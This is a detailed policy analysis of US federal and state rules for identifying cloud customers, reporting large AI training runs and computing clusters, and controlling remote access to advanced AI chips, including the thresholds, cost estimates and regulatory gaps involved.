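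A foreign developer might also have avoided being reported by renting through a US subsidiary. The provider would then have had to report the training only if it had reason to know that the subsidiary was doing it on behalf of its foreign parent.

### Special measures and exemptions

Commerce would also have gained a power to cut off customers, modelled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Treasury used against Huione Group. One proposed heading refers to a "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", where the banking statute has "money laundering". The Secretary could have forbidden or restricted accounts for people in a country from which many attackers obtained American IaaS, or for a single foreign person with a pattern of obtaining it for attacks.

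Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider whether the measure would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would start. According to Commerce's commentary, a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulation no provider would have to act for 180 days, which could give an attacker time to move to other servers.

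Even without the delay, this power would be weaker than Treasury's power to cut foreign banks off from American banks, which largely prevents them from doing business in dollars. A customer that loses access to American servers can still rent from a European or Chinese provider, perhaps at a higher price or with worse chips.

Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a set of procedures for spotting and acting on warning signs. Commerce would have considered whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it joined an industry consortium to share data on abuse. The exemption would not have covered reports on training runs, and Commerce could have revoked it at any time.

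### Twenty-five firms or 1,837

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of US cloud providers and is correct only if no American company resells their services. The Bureau of Industry and Security reached the high figure by adding all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell IaaS. Commerce had no data to narrow the range.

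Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one because it covers about 73 times as many firms and assumes a higher cost per firm, roughly $93,500 instead of $10,800. For the low estimate, Commerce assumed that many providers already had suitable procedures and that the others would update theirs once a year. For the high estimate, it assumed that all providers would have to change their procedures and that new threats would force two extra updates a year.

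The low cost figure is hard to believe for the largest providers. Commerce estimated that identifying, verifying and recording each customer would take 20 minutes. A provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts in a year would need about 33,000 hours, or sixteen full-time employees, for that step alone. Automated checks might reduce this a lot. Neither cost figure includes sales lost to foreign competitors, which was one of the industry's main worries.

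Commerce estimated its own costs at $409,200, but the inputs it gave multiply to $1,023,000: 500 notifications, each reviewed by two employees for ten hours each at $102.30 an hour. Even the larger sum would pay for only about five full-time reviewers, a small fraction of FinCEN's staff.

### The comments and Commerce's answers

Commerce answered the 2021 comments in its proposal but has not answered the 2024 comments. Agencies normally do that when they issue the final rule, and Commerce has not issued one.

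The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commented in both rounds. Its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) warned that customers would have to send scans of identity papers, that hackers would target the collected documents, and that honest foreign customers might choose a provider elsewhere to avoid the risk. Commerce's proposal partly addressed these concerns by dropping identification numbers, allowing verification without documents, and letting a provider keep a description of a document instead of a copy. It also asked for ideas on privacy-protecting technology. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) repeated the objection without discussing these changes. The changes reduce the danger, though a provider that chose to check passports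 would still have to receive them.

ITIF's other early objection, which was harder to meet, was that a provider can't separate foreign customers from American ones without checking everybody, because a foreign attacker can claim to be American. Commerce proposed that providers collect basic data from everyone and use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. It was evidently not sure this would work, because it asked the public whether the data would be enough to tell the two groups apart.

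ITIF and others also doubted that the checks would stop serious attackers, who can use stolen cards, shell companies or accounts bought from verified customers. Commerce recorded this doubt in 2024 but didn't rebut it. A partial answer is that the records were also meant to help investigators. Payment details and connection logs can be useful even when the name is false, though how useful is unknown. Commerce conceded that it could not calculate the number of attacks on the IaaS industry or value the rule's benefits, which supports ITIF's complaint that the government had published little evidence for the plan.

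ITIF doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state that used valid accounts to stay inside some victims' networks for at least five years. Identity checks on people who rent servers would do little about an intruder who is already using a victim's own accounts. The example shows a limit of the rule, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule would stop attackers who do rent servers.

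ITIF argued that banks are a poor model for suspicious activity reports because they see the content of transactions and cloud companies do not. This overstates what banks see, since they often don't know what a payment was for. ITIF also cited cash transactions above $10,000 as a trigger for suspicious activity reports, but these trigger a separate cash report. Its practical objections are stronger. It could not identify a federal body with the staff and expertise to use such reports from cloud companies, and nobody had worked out what level of activity should trigger one. Banks also have legal protection when they report a customer, which cloud companies would lack.

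The AI reports drew different objections. ITIF expected foreign companies to avoid American providers that might disclose their trade secrets to the US government, and thought malicious developers could stay just below any threshold. The trade association NetChoice (2024) supported countering foreign cyber threats but feared that parts of the proposal would stifle AI innovation. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) argued that the reporting requirement ignored the Stored Communications Act, which protects the customer records of most cloud companies. Because Trump's order didn't override existing statutes, Commerce would have had to resolve that conflict before it could enforce the requirement.

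Some groups wanted Commerce to start over. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, calling identity checks costly and ineffective against abuse at scale. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" and asked for reconsideration. The Chamber and ITIF both preferred the approach of a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had recommended a broader strategy against abuse by foreign or domestic attackers. ITIF also wanted to reverse the exemptions, so that providers with good security would be exempt from the start and only careless ones would face extra duties.

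Support was stronger in the first round of comments, in 2021. Many commenters favored record-keeping across a wide range of services, and commenters generally backed verifying all prospective customers, foreign or not. Some opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the purpose of the order. In 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, was more constructive than the trade groups. It began studying how the abuse-deterrence exemption and its consortium could work, drawing on people who had run customer checks in finance.

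### Where the proposal stands

The Commerce Department did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, including its instructions on training reports and on foreign resellers' identification programs. He left in place Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated March 24, extended the underlying emergency for a year beyond April 1, 2026, and listed that order among the steps taken under it. The emergency will lapse in April 2027 unless Trump extends it again.

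Commerce therefore still has a legal basis for the main part of its plan, the identity checks on providers' own foreign customers and the special measures, which came from Trump's Order 13984. It could try to keep the reseller checks too, since that order also mentions sub-lessees. The training reports would be harder to justify. Commerce had based them on Order 14110, and Trump's order never mentions AI, although it does allow the Secretary to use all of the president's IEEPA powers to carry out its purposes.

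Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. The firm selected rules that affect international trade, so the omission is only weak evidence that Commerce has dropped the plan.

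Trump's order set a deadline for proposing rules but none for making them final, so Commerce can leave the proposal pending indefinitely. While it is pending, cloud companies have no duties under it.

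## Reporting by owners of large computing clusters and by AI developers

Identity checks on cloud customers miss a company such as Tern Labs once it trains on its own chips. To know about that training, a government needs Tern to report it, either as the developer of a large model or as the owner of a large cluster. A cluster is a group of machines joined by networks fast enough for them to work on one job.

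President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for this kind of reporting as well as reports on foreign cloud customers. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and cluster owners. Developers would report their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would report its location and total computing power.

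The developer's duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security. One example in the order is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

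### The September 2024 proposal

Before proposing a rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require regular reporting and adjust the order's interim thresholds.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
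| Training run on mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |

The higher minimum network speed would have excluded clusters with 200-gigabit links, which were common in the chip generation before the H100. Under both texts, the machines must be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count as one cluster, so an owner can't get below the reporting threshold just by removing the link between A and C.

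A company that crossed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would email BIS by the next quarterly date: April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

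BIS listed the topics its questions had to cover at a minimum, and they were the same ones the order set for developers: training activities, ownership of weights, red-team results, and other information on safety or national security. The list omits a cluster's location and capacity, which the order required cluster owners to report. Unless BIS added questions, a cloud company that owned a cluster but trained no models would have had almost nothing to answer. No listed topic would have required it to name its customers, though "other information" might have been broad enough for BIS to ask about them.

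The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to American companies and their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It applied whether or not a foreign customer was involved, so an Ohio company training on its own chips would have had to report. A foreign developer renting American machines from abroad would not have had to report. Under the January 2024 proposal, its cloud provider would have done so instead.

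BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, though it also expected to update the thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized the reliance on computing thresholds.

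### The thresholds in chips and days

An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold works out as follows:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At its theoretical peak, such a cluster would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 34% utilization, it would need 34 days.

The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on how operations are counted, and BIS settled two of the choices. It counts a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third as two operations. Counting it as one would raise the number to 200,000 chips. BIS also excluded "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's advertised speed with sparsity is twice as high, and using it would have lowered the number to 50,000.

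BIS did not specify the length of the numbers used in the operations its threshold counts. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers train partly on 8-bit numbers. The owner of 60,000 H100s would have been over the threshold if 8-bit operations were counted and well under it if 16-bit operations were. The TPP measure in export rules avoids this problem by adjusting for length. 100,000 H100s have a total TPP of about 1.6 billion, more than 130 times the 12 million that BIS chose for its November 2026 rule on remote access.

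A company can also reach the training threshold without coming near the cluster threshold. About 9,300 H100s running for a year at 34% utilization perform 10^26 operations. Tern's 4,000 chips would take about two years and four months to do the same work.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The January 2024 proposal relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions. For section 4.2(a), Biden instead used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer industry toward the needs of national defense. The act does not require a foreign interest, so the reporting duty could apply to purely American companies.

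Section 705 of the Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports and record-keeping from "any person", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress clarified that this covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS regularly uses the power for surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for defense.

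Before using the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. Both conditions were fairly easy to meet in 2024, when no agency collected this information. The information must also be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, which is harder to show for AI safety.

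BIS argued that defense contractors will need access to advanced models, that the models must be reliable and secure against attack, and that the government should prepare for adversaries who use them to develop weapons. Asking about contractors' access is close to an ordinary industrial study, because it concerns who can supply what. Requiring quarterly reports, with no end date, on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is further from such a study. BIS said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger. A court might accept that argument, but it would no longer have to defer to BIS's reading of the statute.

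Section 705 is also narrower than a banking law. It covers reports and records, so BIS could plausibly ask a cloud company to list its largest customers. But it doesn't clearly let BIS require a provider to verify a customer's passport before opening an account, or to close the account of a customer who refuses to show one.

Willful refusal to comply is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. At $2 per chip per hour, $10,000 would rent a cluster at the threshold for three minutes. A large company would probably care more about the possible prison term and a court order to comply. If a company asks, the government must keep its answers confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense.

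Writers on the Act disagree about how far it should reach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from July 2024, lists the Act among the promising existing powers but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. An article in the legal publication Lawfare notes that Biden used only the Act's power to gather information, not its power to make companies put government contracts first, and that his order makes it harder for AI companies to argue that the Act doesn't apply to them at all. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls for Congress to reconsider the Act and quotes former senator Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

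### After January 2025

BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110, and the proposal went no further. Trump's Order 14409 (2026) expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in May that the administration had no authority to make developers submit their models for vetting.

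The revocation did not change the statute. BIS sent its January 2024 survey before it proposed any rule, so an administration that wanted the same information could probably send another survey. The new survey would need a defined purpose, and the statute would have to be in force.

The second condition is uncertain because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that are exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not among them. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 but let it lapse in October and November 2025. The current expiry date is December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). That division is part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's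 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Section 705 gives the president its powers for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but it is unclear whether that wording would still apply if section 705 itself had expired.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill would also bar the president from using the survey power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning data whose disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment or unfairness. BIS could still ask how many chips a company owns, but it would have trouble getting the home addresses and identity numbers that banks collect from customers. The survey power would therefore become a worse basis for bank-style reports on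 individuals. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

### California's cluster section

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, came close to putting bank-style duties on cluster operators, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill was mainly about the safety of large models. Its section 22604 would have required anyone operating a computing cluster, as the bill defined it, to identify certain customers, whether American or foreign.

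The bill defined a cluster much as Order 14110 did, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, but it did not require the machines to be in a single building. Duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 that generally meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices.

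The operator would have collected the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number, and assessed whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It would have logged the IP addresses the customer connected from and the time of each connection. It would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models, a requirement that went beyond the 2024 federal proposals. The operator would have kept records of these steps for seven years, two more than banks do, and given them to the state attorney general on request, but it would not have had to report routinely.

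In other ways the section was looser than banking rules. It did not require operators to identify beneficial owners, and a company could give corporate contact details instead of a named person's. It explicitly required operators to validate the information only for customers who repeatedly used that much computing, so a customer with one large job could probably have given a false business purpose without anyone checking it. Penalties were up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for a related series of violations.

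The $100 million condition would have weakened the duty as computing became cheaper. At 34% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 82 million H100-hours, so a model trained with that many operations would no longer have been covered once the average price fell below roughly $1.22 an hour. The bill raised the dollar figure with inflation, which would have slightly strengthened this effect. A state agency was to revise the operations threshold each year from 2027, but it could not change the dollar amount.

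A reseller without its own machines would not clearly have "operated" a cluster. In Tern's case, the cloud company would have recorded the reseller's name, and the section did not require the company to identify the reseller's customers.

### Three state laws on developers

The state laws that did pass no longer covered cluster operators. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and other major modifications. This rule is clearer than the BIS proposal, which defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns and did not specify whether a developer had to add successive processes together.

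SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, who must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the $500 million threshold. It requires published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

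A provider that only rents out chips falls outside all three, because each puts its duties on the developer of a model. A cloud company that also trains frontier models is covered for those models, but that does not require it to find out what its customers are training. New York's revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up with wealthy investors and few sales could rent 40,000 chips, use more than 10^26 operations to train a model in three months, and stay below the revenue threshold.

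### In-house training and mid-sized rentals

The measures differ most in how they treat companies that train on their own chips and companies that rent a moderate number. The last column of this table uses Tern's first project, 4,000 H100s for sixty days, as its example.

| Measure | Who bears the duty | Covers in-house training above 10^26 operations? | Covers Tern's rental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer proposal, January 2024 | US cloud provider | No | Yes, if Tern or one of its main owners is foreign |
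| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | Developer or cluster owner | Yes | No |
| SB 1047's cluster section | Cluster operator | No; other sections covered the developer | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developer | Yes, mostly for companies with high revenue | No |

Reporting by cluster owners and AI developers covers the training that companies do on their own computers, which customer records miss. Reports on clusters also help officials check the reports on training. If only a dozen sites can perform 10^26 operations within a few months, an official who knows where they are can ask what each one has been used for.

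That check fails for smaller clusters. Suppose a developer splits its training among four providers in turn, renting 10,000 H100s from each for 85 days. After 340 days, the training has used more than 10^26 operations. Each provider has hosted a quarter of the work, and none needs a cluster large enough to require reporting. Under the BIS proposal, the government would have learned of the training only from the developer. A provider could even own 400,000 chips in twenty separate clusters of 20,000 without having to report any of them.

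The restaurant owner's bank reports her $12,000 deposit whether or not she wants it to. A developer that reports on itself is more like a taxpayer whose employer sends no wage form to the tax office. Most large companies would probably comply, since their training runs are hard to hide and they have much to lose. Self-reporting is weaker when a developer has a reason to stay quiet, and this matters more when the threshold is low. The order's interim threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s can perform in about 34 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost around $160,000, and only the developer would have had a duty to report.

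## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The measures the US government proposed in 2024 would not have covered a Malaysian company that buys its own Nvidia chips and rents them to a customer from Shanghai, because the company is not American and doesn't resell an American cloud service. BIS now regulates such companies through the chips, which stay subject to US export rules after they leave the country, although lawyers dispute whether those rules can extend to renting out computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about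 whether to issue it.

### How renting became the main route

In October 2023, BIS began to require a license for sending advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this mainly to data centers that sold computing power to Chinese customers, and probably in part to smuggling.

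In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, BIS published a much broader measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with exceptions for trusted destinations and approved data centers. It also put the first export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

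Under a worldwide license requirement, BIS could have examined almost any foreign data center before the chips shipped. Now a data center in Poland can normally buy the chips without a license unless it serves customers from the listed countries, so whether it needs a license depends on facts about its customers that BIS doesn't have.

BIS kept the worldwide scope of a related provision, the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule applies US export controls to chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology. Its scope matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips.

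### Which chips and which customers

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rules on exporting goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. It covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which BIS classifies under the codes 3A090 and 4A090. It also covers related software and technology, and products under other codes that contain these chips, such as encryption equipment. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry. In the rule, BIS calls the covered products "SI" items, for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

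Foreign-made products are often exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Section 744.24 has no such exemption. A Polish server maker that builds covered American chips into its own machines can't rely on the usual exemption if it knows the machines are for a restricted use.

A supplier needs a license to export covered items, reexport them between foreign countries, or transfer them within one if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that gives restricted companies more computing power than permitted. Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability that they are going there. BIS can also notify a supplier that a particular shipment presents an unacceptable risk and needs a license, even if the supplier had no such knowledge.

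A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the BIS list of 22 countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Dutch subsidiary of a Shanghai company is therefore restricted, but the Beijing office of an American company is not. A London start-up owned by a Chinese citizen is apparently not restricted either, because its owner is a person and not a parent company.

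Unlike the 2024 proposal for cloud customers, this test clearly covers the subsidiaries of a large listed company in Shanghai that has no single big shareholder. The test is harder to apply to joint ventures. If a Chinese company and a Singaporean company each own half of a firm in Singapore, it isn't obvious which of them, if either, is the ultimate parent.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group as any entity located in a listed country, or owned or controlled by people there. BIS uses the narrower headquarters test for the license requirement. It applies the wider test to due diligence, where suppliers and data centers must look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. On that wording, a supplier has to ask about the Chinese half of the joint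 venture, but the answer doesn't automatically mean it needs a license.

### Twelve million TPP

The permitted amount is 12 million in aggregate TPP, or about 750 Nvidia H100s at roughly 16,000 each. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit as they improve, about 571 if each is rated at 21,000.

BIS set the threshold far below the level at which Biden's 2023 order would have required reports. At 34% utilization, 750 H100s would need more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations. The low threshold makes more sense given that BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

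TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental apparently doesn't matter. A restricted customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years is under it, even though it gets far more computation. Providers can check a limit on speed more easily than a limit on total computation, because they know at the time of sale how many chips the customer is renting and don't have to keep a running total.

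Suppose the Polish data center rents 400 H100s to a chatbot company from Beijing and 400 to an unrelated carmaker from Shenzhen:

400 × 16,000 = 6.4 million TPP for each customer

6.4 million + 6.4 million = 12.8 million TPP for the two together

The data center needs a license if BIS adds all restricted customers together, but not if it counts each customer separately. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle which method applies, because it may refer only to adding up chips. In its explanation of the rule, BIS first describes computing power supplied "to or for an entity" from a listed country, and a few lines later it refers to volumes supplied to "companies". The singular favors separate counting, while the plural fits either reading. The National Law Review summary follows the singular, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*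 (2026) refers to power available to "covered entities". Morrison Foerster lists how aggregation works among the main issues that companies should raise in their comments.

The carmaker and the chatbot company can't easily pool their chips to train one large model, so counting them separately fits the purpose of the rule better. But if BIS counted every legal entity separately, a Chinese group could have two subsidiaries rent 700 chips each. BIS could prevent that by adding together the chips of customers that share an ultimate parent and counting unrelated customers separately. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious data center operator will probably add together the chips of all its restricted customers. The carmaker's lawful rental could then become a problem when the chatbot company signs its contract, and neither customer would have any way of knowing.

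BIS also counts chips across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Polish company gives one restricted customer 300 H100s in each of three linked buildings, the total is 900 chips, or 14.4 million TPP. Cloud companies often link their sites this way so that one can take over when another fails. The test could therefore cover a good deal of ordinary cloud business.

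Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Separation would also create a loophole. A customer with 700 chips in each of three unconnected buildings would have 2,100 chips, with no site over the threshold. It would have trouble training one model on all of them, but it could easily run trained models there. It could get the same result by renting 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers.

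### Changes of use after delivery

Export controls traditionally concern goods that cross a border. Under section 744.24, however, a data center may need a license for chips it has already installed, because the export regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user.

If the chatbot company grows from 400 chips to 900, the Polish data center passes the threshold without any new shipment. According to BIS, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must then get a license. This applies even if that party bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export.

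The phrase leaves some doubt about who should apply. If a supply chain like Tern's, with a leasing company, a cloud company and a reseller, served a customer from Shanghai in Poland, the reseller would know about the customer but the leasing company probably would not. The cloud company is the most likely applicant because it controls how many chips the reseller gets. The companies could divide the work by contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises them to decide now who is responsible for licensing and reporting.

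A supplier that ships covered chips without a license must notify the recipient that restricted use above the threshold will require a license, and that the recipient must follow the BIS guidance on knowing its customers. A data center that has received this notice would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the rules.

### Resellers and companies that train for others

Section 744.24 covers direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, so that company need not be the data center's own customer. For example, the Polish data center might rent 2,000 chips to a reseller in Prague that passes 1,000 of them on to a Shanghai firm. The data center would need a license if it had knowledge of the arrangement.

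This look-through requires a data center to learn something about its customers' customers. It is stricter than the ordinary rule for banks, which covers a company's owners but not its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that existing contracts may not entitle data centers to that information. A reseller may also be reluctant to give its customer list to a supplier that could approach those customers directly.

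The word "for" extends the control to some work in which the restricted company never uses the machines. Jones Day describes a license requirement for remote access used to train or supply models that go to restricted companies. A clear example is a Warsaw laboratory that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model under contract for a bank in Beijing. The data center operator sees a Polish customer with Polish owners, and would learn of the Chinese client only by asking what the rental is for.

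Other cases are less clear. A model host in Warsaw might run a model on 5,000 chips for thousands of customers, including a Beijing company that accounts for 1% of use. Counting only that company's share gives about 50 chips, well under the threshold, but counting every chip that serves it gives 5,000. The share seems the more sensible measure, and the host could estimate it from billing records. A laboratory might also train a model and publish the weights for anyone to download, including people in Beijing. If "for" means "on behalf of", the control doesn't cover this, since no restricted company ordered the work.

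### License, records and reports

Each part of the rule puts information about customers in different hands:

| Duty | Who bears it | What it concerns | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Supplier, or the data center's owner or operator after a change of use | Access above 12 million TPP for restricted companies | BIS, before the access begins |
| Records | Supplier | The data center's customer checks and its customers' ownership | The supplier keeps it; BIS can ask for it |
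| Notice | Supplier that ships without a license | The need for a license if the use changes | The recipient |
| Monthly report | Supplier | Chips for US-headquartered companies in five countries | BIS |
| Recommender report | Companies that rely on the exclusion | Use for commercial recommender systems | BIS |

BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it has promised neither approval nor refusal.

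The record-keeping duty comes closest to what banks do. To show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use, a supplier has to obtain and keep records of the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The supplier doesn't have to meet those customers or copy their passports. The public summaries of the duty don't include a fixed list of customer details like the one banks use, so the quality of the records will depend on what suppliers decide to ask for.

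If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, that is a "red flag", the BIS term for a warning sign that a supplier must resolve before shipping. A supplier that ships anyway takes a serious risk, because the regulations allow BIS to infer knowledge from willful avoidance of facts.

A bank that turns away an evasive customer may also have to file a suspicious activity report, but a chip supplier that abandons a sale can apparently do so without telling BIS. The reports in section 744.24 and the accompanying provisions are conditions for exclusions from licensing, and a supplier that abandons a sale has no exclusion to claim. The data center could then approach a less careful supplier, which would not know about the earlier refusal.

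The monthly reports come from a separate part of the rule, which covers where chips are sent. Anyone who sends covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion to China is too high there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because BIS also restored older license requirements for several groups of countries, which Morrison Foerster describes separately from the five.

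Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the supplier reports to BIS each month. BIS will learn from these reports where the chips went, but the reports don't replace a check on who rents them. An American cloud company could receive 5,000 H100s in Malaysia under the exclusion, but would still need a license under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. A Malaysian-owned competitor would need a license just to receive the chips, even if all its customers were local hospitals.

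The other exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS thinks online shops and social media companies that use chips this way don't pose the same security threat. According to Legal 500, the exclusion comes with reporting duties and doesn't cover systems that include generative models. The limit on generative models may narrow the exclusion considerably, since companies have begun to build them into their recommenders. It is also hard for a data center to check whether a customer qualifies, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. The operator would have to tell the two apart by patterns of use or rely on the customer's word.

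### The 90-day deadline

A data center that was already supplying restricted companies above the threshold before November 19 has 90 days from that date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. It must have the license by then, so a pending application may not be enough. Unusually, BIS warns of "future export restrictions" rather than a fine. These would cut the operator off from new chips, and could do more damage than a fine to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

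Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks BIS left important questions open about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day grace period. For example, it may be unclear whether a contract signed in October for chips that start running in December qualifies, because the data center was not yet providing the computing power when the rule appeared. Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period.

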